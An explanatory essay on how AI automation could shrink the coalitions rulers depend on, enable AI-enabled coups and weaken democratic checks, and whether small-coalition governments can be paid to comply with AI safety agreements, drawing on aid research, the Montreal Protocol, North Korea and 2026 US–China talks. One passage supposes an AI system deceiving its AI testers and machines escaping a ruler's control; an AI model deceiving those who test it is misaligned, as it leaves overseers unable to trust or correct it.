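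Election rules bind a leader only while enough people would stop obeying him if he ignored the rules. If AI took over those people's work, he could have fewer people to satisfy in practice, even though the rules still required the same number of votes.

### Why rulers need people

Even a dictator depends on others, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. Soldiers fight for him, officials carry out his decisions and workers produce the wealth he taxes. Any of them can refuse, and people's reluctance to follow illegal or cruel orders has often restrained rulers. An AI system trained to obey one person would not refuse. A ruler could eventually use such systems to replace even the allies who helped him to power, and would then need almost no supporters.

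The argument is about AI that outperforms top experts at military and political work and can control robots. No such AI existed when the report appeared in April 2025, though many researchers and company leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. AI could change surveillance sooner, because surveillance doesn't require robots. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) cites research finding that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that these purchases help suppress it.

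Carvalho focuses mainly on the economy. Governments expanded schools and health care partly because employers needed healthy, educated workers. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food and a steward to run his estate. If AI and robots could do all this work, rich and powerful people would have no material interest in anyone else's health or education. Many public goods might then become club goods. For example, a small circle could pay for research into ageing and keep the results to itself.

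Tax revenue would also fall, because people who lose their jobs stop paying income tax just when more of them need support. The government would then have to raise more from AI companies, which would gain a say in how it spent the money. In selectorate terms, the companies would replace the workers in the coalition. The forum post *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* compares such a state to one funded by oil, and oil-funded rulers have less to lose by keeping their citizens poor. Carvalho presents all this as a worst case, not a forecast.

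How likely AI is to reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs depends on why rulers ever gave other people a say. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed researchers' explanations and considered how automation would affect each one.

| Why rulers may have shared power | How automation could remove the reason | What could preserve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growing equality made democracy less costly for the rich, because the poor had less to gain by taxing them | Income shifts to the owners of computing power and data | AI may not increase inequality; some research finds that it narrows gaps within occupations |
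| States needed citizens to fight in wars and pay for them | Drones and robots replace soldiers | Wars still cost taxes, and cheap drones could arm citizens too |
| Employers needed educated workers | AI does skilled work | Companies still compete for engineers, though they need few of them |

European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, which supports the explanation based on armies. But there are few such cases, and the same countries were also industrialising, so it's hard to isolate the effect of war.

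Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind modern democracy, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not especially likely to be democratic. This is weak evidence because strikers and protesters can threaten a ruler without guns. The review also leaves out revolutions, and it cites economists who attribute voting reforms in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany to fear of unrest.

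### How threats change the coalition

In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) studied how leaders of about 160 countries changed W when they were in danger. In their theory, a leader who fears a revolution widens the coalition so that more people gain from his rule. A leader who fears a coup purges disloyal insiders and shares their rewards among those who remain.

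To test this, they estimated each leader's risk of a coup or revolution from protests, economic growth, time in office, and whether the leader had a fatal illness. They then measured how W changed between the year before and two years after. They used estimated risks because a leader who sees a coup coming will usually try to prevent it, so actual coups are a poor measure of the danger leaders faced. The table applies their estimates to three coalition sizes.

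| W at the start, from 0 to 1 | Change in W if the risk of revolution rises by 10 percentage points | Change in W if the risk of a coup rises by 10 percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | +0.011 | −0.001 |
| 0.4 | +0.010 | −0.041 |
| 0.8 | −0.005 | −0.007 |

Fear of revolution slightly widens small and medium-sized coalitions, while fear of a coup shrinks medium-sized ones by about four times as much. Neither has much effect on the largest coalitions. Actual coups and revolutions had no consistent effect on coalition size.

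The estimated risks are rough, because they explain less than 10 percent of the variation in coups and revolutions within countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected this, since leaders are likely to prevent predictable coups. They may be right, but a poor forecasting model would also explain little of the variation.

AI could affect the risk of both revolutions and coups. Surveillance that prevents protests would lower the risk of revolution, which is a ruler's main reason to widen his coalition. Machines that replace officers would lower the risk of a coup by officers, but the people who build and maintain the machines could become a new danger, and a frightened ruler might purge them. A ruler who dismisses a general has always needed another one, which limits purges. If software can do the general's job, the ruler can shrink his coalition and keep it small.

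A ruler's insiders have reason to object to AI that would let him rule with fewer supporters, since they favor a small coalition only if they remain in it. But they would have to resist before the AI was ready, while he still needed them.

### What could keep coalitions large?

The same data are somewhat reassuring about established democracies. Even when leaders were safe, W typically moved about three times as far in three years when it started at 0.4 as when it started at 0.8. But all the leaders in the study needed human soldiers and officials. As *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* notes, democracies prevent coups through legitimacy, professional norms and the many officials who can block an order. All three work because anyone who seizes power needs many people to cooperate.

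Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, accepts in *Extreme power concentration* that power might stay dispersed by default. Voters, journalists and civil society groups would fight to keep their influence if they could tell what was happening, and competition could give ordinary people access to very capable AI. But in an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar warned that elections, laws and the threat of strikes could remain formally in place but no longer have much effect. A strike, for example, would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

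Carvalho thinks the danger would be smaller if advanced AI became cheap, because companies and governments could not then coerce people by cutting off their access. Cheap AI looked more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an inexpensive open model in January 2025. But running AI on a large scale takes chips and data centres that a few companies control. Workers replaced by AI would also lose their leverage, no matter how many companies sold it.

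Spreading AI widely is also risky. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that private groups with powerful AI could become too strong for a state to govern. The state's leader might still need millions of votes but be unable to enforce a safety standard.

Automation will probably take time, and machines will need people for a while. Bullock and colleagues describe a fraud-detection system that correctly identified fake companies, but the tax department that received its warnings had no clear process for acting on them. The forum post *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* adds that autonomous forces need supplies, maintenance and organisation. They also need protection from hackers, and *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because attackers can use it remotely.

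A ruler's coalition might therefore shrink but not disappear, with engineers, chip suppliers and data-centre owners replacing generals and officials. These people would have less reason than almost anyone to support slower AI development.

Governments can also deliberately preserve people's leverage over rulers. Forethought recommends that AI systems obey the law, not just their operators, that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup. Such rules would keep W large by requiring many people's consent even where machines do the work. Forethought wrote these rules for democracies and concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of them.

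### What a smaller coalition would mean for catastrophic risk

In the selectorate model, shrinking a ruler's coalition reduces spending on public goods most where the coalition is now large. With the invented figures used earlier, cutting a coalition from 5,000 to 100 reduces spending on the public good from 96 percent of revenue to 22 percent, while cutting one from ten to one reduces it only from 2.5 percent to about 0.25 percent. If AI shrank coalitions, governments would therefore become more alike, mainly because those with large coalitions would come to resemble those with small ones. Rulers who provide public goods because they fear unrest, as China's leaders seem to, might also provide less if surveillance removed that fear.

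The leader whose coalition fell from 5,000 to 100 would keep 55 percent of revenue instead of 2 percent. He would have more to lose personally from a catastrophe, but not enough to make up for his weaker incentive to protect lives.

The independence that AI offers him would also raise the price of restraint. Suppose a ruler with 1,000 supporters keeps 14.6 percent of revenue, and a new AI system would let him manage with ten supporters and keep 72.5 percent. He expects ten more years in office, and the system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe as soon as he deploys it. If he deploys it now, he can expect

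0.9 × 10 × 0.725 = 6.5 years' worth of revenue

If he spends a year testing it, and q is the chance of catastrophe that remains, he can expect

0.146 + (1 − q) × 9 × 0.725

Testing is worthwhile for the ruler only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to about 2 percent or less. If the system raised the country's revenue by a fifth without changing his coalition, a cut from 10 percent to about 9 percent would be enough. The calculation doesn't include the value he places on staying alive, which is a reason to wait, or on staying in office, which may lead him to hurry.

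A ruler who relied on machines would have good reason to make sure they obeyed him. Hadshar suggests that fear of AI turning on its user could deter some people from using it to seek power. But a ruler who had replaced his officials and engineers would have lost the people most likely to warn him. If an AI system deceived its testers, and those testers were also AI systems, he might never find out.

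Hadshar is unsure whether concentrated power would increase or reduce other AI risks. A developer with no rivals would have no need to cut corners on safety, but the struggle to become that developer could make everyone more reckless. Audits of what AI systems have learned to pursue would help in either case, because they make it harder for a person or an AI system to tamper with another system's goals. A ruler who wanted machines loyal only to himself would have a reason to keep independent auditors out, even if they were the most likely to notice the machines escaping his control.

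## Can small-coalition rulers be paid to comply with international agreements?

A ruler who keeps independent auditors away from his AI systems might let them in if another government paid him. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that governments often buy policies from each other, usually with foreign aid, and that rulers with small coalitions charge the least.

### Why small coalitions sell cheaply

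*Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2007) set out the model, and *A Political Economy of Aid* (2009) developed it. A rich government wants a concession from a poor one, such as a military base or a vote at the United Nations. The poor country's people dislike the concession, so its ruler loses support by granting it. He has to compensate only his winning coalition for this loss.

Suppose the concession costs each of the country's million people 1 unit. A ruler with ten supporters can repay them with 10 units and ignore everyone else. A ruler with 5,000 supporters needs 5,000 units to repay them privately, but a public good might be cheaper. If one costs 100 units and is worth 1 unit to everybody, it repays his supporters and the rest of the country for 100 units. Paying him to comply then costs ten times as much as paying the small-coalition ruler, instead of 500 times as much.

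Suppose the concession is worth 0.1 units to each of the donor's 5,000 supporters, or 500 units in total. Any price between 10 and 500 then suits both the donor and the ruler with ten supporters, while the other 999,990 people in his country lose 1 unit each. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that aid benefits the leaders on both sides and harms the recipient's citizens, but does not harm the donor's citizens.

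An AI safety agreement would be better for those citizens because it would protect them too. The ruler's supporters might still demand payment for the contracts and weapons they gave up.

### What aid has bought

To test the model, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied aid from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, between 1960 and 2001. Donors were wealthy and had large coalitions. Relatively poor countries with small coalitions were the most likely to get aid, but among recipients, those with larger coalitions got more. The model predicts this pattern because leaders with small coalitions will make policy concessions for less aid, so donors readily make deals with them but each gives less.

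Richer recipients also got more aid, which is hard to explain as charity. But a donor who wanted to reward good government would also give more to countries with large coalitions. The results show where the money went, so they are only indirect evidence that recipients did what donors wanted.

The UN Security Council provides a cleaner test. Ten of its 15 seats go to temporary members, who serve for two years. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found that American aid to a country rose by 59 percent, or about $16 million a year, when it joined. In years when the Council dealt with major crises, the increase was about $45 million. Aid fell back when the country's term ended, so the seat is the most plausible cause.

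The money doesn't seem to have helped the recipients' people. In *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that temporary members' economies shrank by 3.5 percent over four years relative to those of similar countries. Press freedom also declined, and the damage was greatest in non-democracies. Bermeo is more optimistic about aid in general in *Aid is Not Oil* (2016), where she found that aid was associated with less democratisation only during the Cold War, when donors cared more about keeping allies.

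A Security Council vote is unusually easy to buy because it is public and can't be secretly reversed. An AI safety agreement, by contrast, would require a ruler to do something, or refrain from doing it, for years.

### Ozone and plutonium

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India refused to join without help paying for the phase-out. In 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Rich countries have since contributed more than $4 billion. By 2010, developing countries had almost entirely stopped using CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals.

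The fund pays the extra cost of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory, so the factory's owner has little reason to resist. This is good evidence that payment can bring reluctant countries into an agreement, but it doesn't show that rulers with small coalitions cost less to bring in. India's government needed far more supporters to stay in power than China's did, and it also held out for money.

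Some Chinese factories later cheated. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that emissions of the banned gas had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government, which may not have known about the cheating, cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Foreign scientists could detect the gas without the government's permission.

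The United States tried to buy a more valuable concession from North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze a reactor and a plutonium plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and arranged for an international consortium to build two reactors less suited to making bombs. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the reactors' cost of about $4.6 billion.

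The deal worked at Yongbyon for eight years. Inspectors stayed at the site, North Korea produced no plutonium there, and it never finished the larger reactors. The United States contributed only about $400 million, mostly for fuel.

It failed for several reasons:

- North Korea secretly bought equipment for enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb that inspectors at Yongbyon couldn't see. The agreement had postponed full inspections until much of the first new reactor was complete.
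- The Americans and their partners delivered late. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress weeks after its signing, and fuel shipments were often delayed. The target date for the new reactors was 2003, but builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002.
- George W. Bush, who became president in 2001, distrusted the agreement that Bill Clinton had made.
- Kim Jong Il relied heavily on the army, and fuel oil was a poor substitute for a bomb in the eyes of his generals.

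In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea about its uranium programme. The fuel shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb. Its small-coalition ruler had agreed to a deal in return for modest aid, but he had not given up what the Americans most wanted.

### The price of honesty

Suppose a ruler with ten supporters would lose 10 units a year by ending a dangerous programme. A payment of 10 units a year is enough to get him to sign an agreement to end it. But he could continue the programme in secret and still collect the money, so he needs a larger payment to comply.

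Assume that the buyer stops paying once he is caught, that he keeps the programme anyway, as North Korea did, and that a benefit next year is worth 0.9 of the same benefit now. If P is the annual payment and d is the chance each year of catching him, he complies honestly only when

P/0.1 ≥ P/[1 − 0.9(1 − d)] + 10/0.1

The left side is the value of being paid for ever. The first term on the right is the payments he can expect before he is caught, and the second is the value of the programme. The table also gives the result for the leader with 5,000 supporters, who needed 100 units.

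| Chance of being caught each year | Annual payment for honesty, ruler with 10 supporters | Annual payment for honesty, leader with 5,000 supporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 12 | 122 |
| 10% | 21 | 211 |
| 1% | 121 | 1,211 |

A small-coalition ruler's compliance costs less to buy, but secrecy can cancel out the savings. If he has a 1 percent chance of being caught cheating, paying him to comply costs about as much as paying a large-coalition leader who has a 50 percent chance. The chances may not differ that much in real countries, but a free press and officials who can safely talk to it make cheating harder to hide.

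*Buying Influence* argues that conditions on aid work only if the recipient believes the donor will enforce them, and that donors with commercial interests in a country are less convincing. A government whose companies want to sell chips might therefore struggle to persuade a ruler that it would stop the sales if he broke the agreement.

Payments can also give the recipient a reason to prolong the problem. Under carbon-trading schemes linked to the Kyoto Protocol, chemical plants earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas they produced as waste. Wara (2007), in *Is the global carbon market working?*, estimated that the credits would be worth €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found that Russian plants produced more of the waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it. Similarly, a ruler paid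 each year not to finish a dangerous AI system would profit from keeping it nearly finished. Paying him once to give up something he can't rebuild would avoid this, but he could easily keep a copy of the software.

A deal may also end when either leader leaves office. Small-coalition rulers tend to stay in office longer, which makes them better partners in this respect, but new ones can be risky. *Coming into Money* (Licht 2009) found that autocrats benefit more from aid as their coalitions become firmer. Until then, aid can destabilise them, perhaps because it makes their office more attractive to rivals.

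### Punishing the leader

A government that pays a ruler to comply can also threaten him. In *Punishing the Prince* (2008), Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith propose that governments refuse to cooperate with a leader who broke an agreement and resume as soon as someone replaces him. His supporters then have a reason to remove him. If he knows they will, he keeps the agreement, and other governments can trust him.

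Foreign punishment works best against leaders who are easy to replace. In the earlier illustration, a supporter who brought down her ruler could expect to lose about 91 percent of her satisfaction in a coalition of ten, but only about 1 percent in a coalition of 5,000. Leaving aside whatever a challenger offers, punishment that reduced each supporter's satisfaction by 5 percent would turn members of the large coalition against their leader, but not members of the small one.

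McGillivray and Smith (2004) found some support for this in trade. A change of leader altered trading relations much more in autocracies than in democracies, as one would expect if other countries deal with autocrats personally. But many other policies also change when an autocrat falls.

The theory therefore implies that governments must rely more on paying small-coalition rulers, because the threat of removal is weak. They could make punishment more effective by aiming it at the coalition. Freezing generals' foreign bank accounts, for example, takes private goods away from the people the ruler needs. But leader-specific punishment could backfire against the ruler of a major AI power, because a ruler who expects foreigners to overthrow him has more reason to race.

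### What could buy AI safety?

The United States has already traded access to AI technology for a policy concession from a small-coalition government. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, after G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Consistent with the model, the benefits went to a company chaired by a member of the ruling family, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who is the president's brother and national security adviser. The main concession concerned China, but a government offering such a deal could ask for safety tests in the same way.

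| What a government could offer | Can it take the offer back? | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | No, once they have arrived | They add to the computing power that the agreement may be trying to limit |
| Computing power rented in foreign data centres | Yes | The owner needs to know what the customer is running |
| Lower tariffs or market access | Yes | These reward exporters more than generals |
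| Shared safety tools | No | They may reveal secrets, and a ruler who isn't worried will pay little for them |

Rented computing power looks like the best form of payment when the buyer expects cheating, because the buyer can cut off access the same day. Shared tools are more like the Multilateral Fund because they make compliance cheaper. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a possible template. US nuclear weapons experts have tested Anthropic's models since 2024 and helped develop filters for dangerous nuclear questions, and Anthropic is sharing the method with other American developers.

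Compliance is harder to verify for AI than for ozone-depleting chemicals or plutonium. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre, and satellites could find large new buildings and power lines. But the same chips can run a weather forecast or train a dangerous model, and no instrument in a neighbouring country can distinguish the two uses. Foreigners can test any model a company releases, but not a more capable one it keeps for its own use or for the army.

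Payment is most promising for smaller states that host data centres or might otherwise let careless developers operate. The least careful developer can account for much of the danger, so a modest payment to one such government could be worthwhile.

### Why a large power costs more

The basic example assumes that everyone loses the same amount from a concession, so the price of compliance depends on the number of supporters. But the losses from slowing AI would fall mainly on people in the coalition. If a delay costs AI companies and generals $1 billion, the ruler has to repay them roughly $1 billion, whether they number ten or a thousand.

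He may also fear losing power. The ruler with 1,000 supporters in a country with $1 trillion of revenue kept $146 billion a year. If slowing AI raised his chance of immediately losing office by five percentage points, and he otherwise expected ten more years in power, he would want $73 billion in compensation. That is more than the roughly $65 billion the United States spent on foreign aid in 2023. American voters are unlikely to support paying that much to their main rival.

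A payment can also lose value as the recipient builds its own substitutes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip China may buy with a licence. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s while developing its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. China might offer more for better chips, but the US would be more reluctant to sell them.

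Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that experts disagree about whether safety talks require looser or tighter chip controls. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith and that only "maximum pressure" on chips will change its calculations. Chip controls hurt firms and officials whom China's leaders need, so they are better targeted than a broad embargo. But they also give those leaders a reason to make their own chips, and pressure can win a concession only if Washington is willing to ease it in return.

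### The US–China talks of 2026

China came to its first official AI talks with the United States, in Geneva in May 2024, hoping for something like a side payment. Singer and colleagues write that the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The talks achieved little. Later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but according to Asia Society, the Geneva talks did not continue after the American president changed.

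Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The talks would end a two-year freeze, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in Concordia AI's newsletter. Bessent said the aim was to keep advanced models away from non-state groups. But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* lists AI among the important issues that received only "a light touch".

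China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This could make it easier to exchange tariff cuts or chips for safety measures, because the same officials handle both trade and AI. No such exchange has been announced.

Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed on regular talks about "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and on an incident channel. They settled few details, leaving unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident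 channel*). That seems to rule out an international inspectorate, which a serious deal might need.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened controls on chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Washington was therefore restricting rented access to chips, the inducement it could most easily withdraw.

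Three days later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne. Ng (2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) reports that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

These agreements don't show whether payment works, because neither leader had to give up much. Even the promise on military AI requires little of a ruler, because he wants to command his own weapons anyway. Experts expected progress mainly on measures like these. In a survey described in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, specialists in US–China relations gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software.

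A more demanding agreement would also need institutions that neither country has. Asia Society finds that the American agency with the most expertise in testing AI has no power over releases and depends on voluntary arrangements with companies, and that China has no body with clear authority to assess the most advanced models. If Trump offered chips in exchange for a verified limit on dangerous systems and Xi accepted, the two governments would still have to decide who would verify it. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unfinished business.
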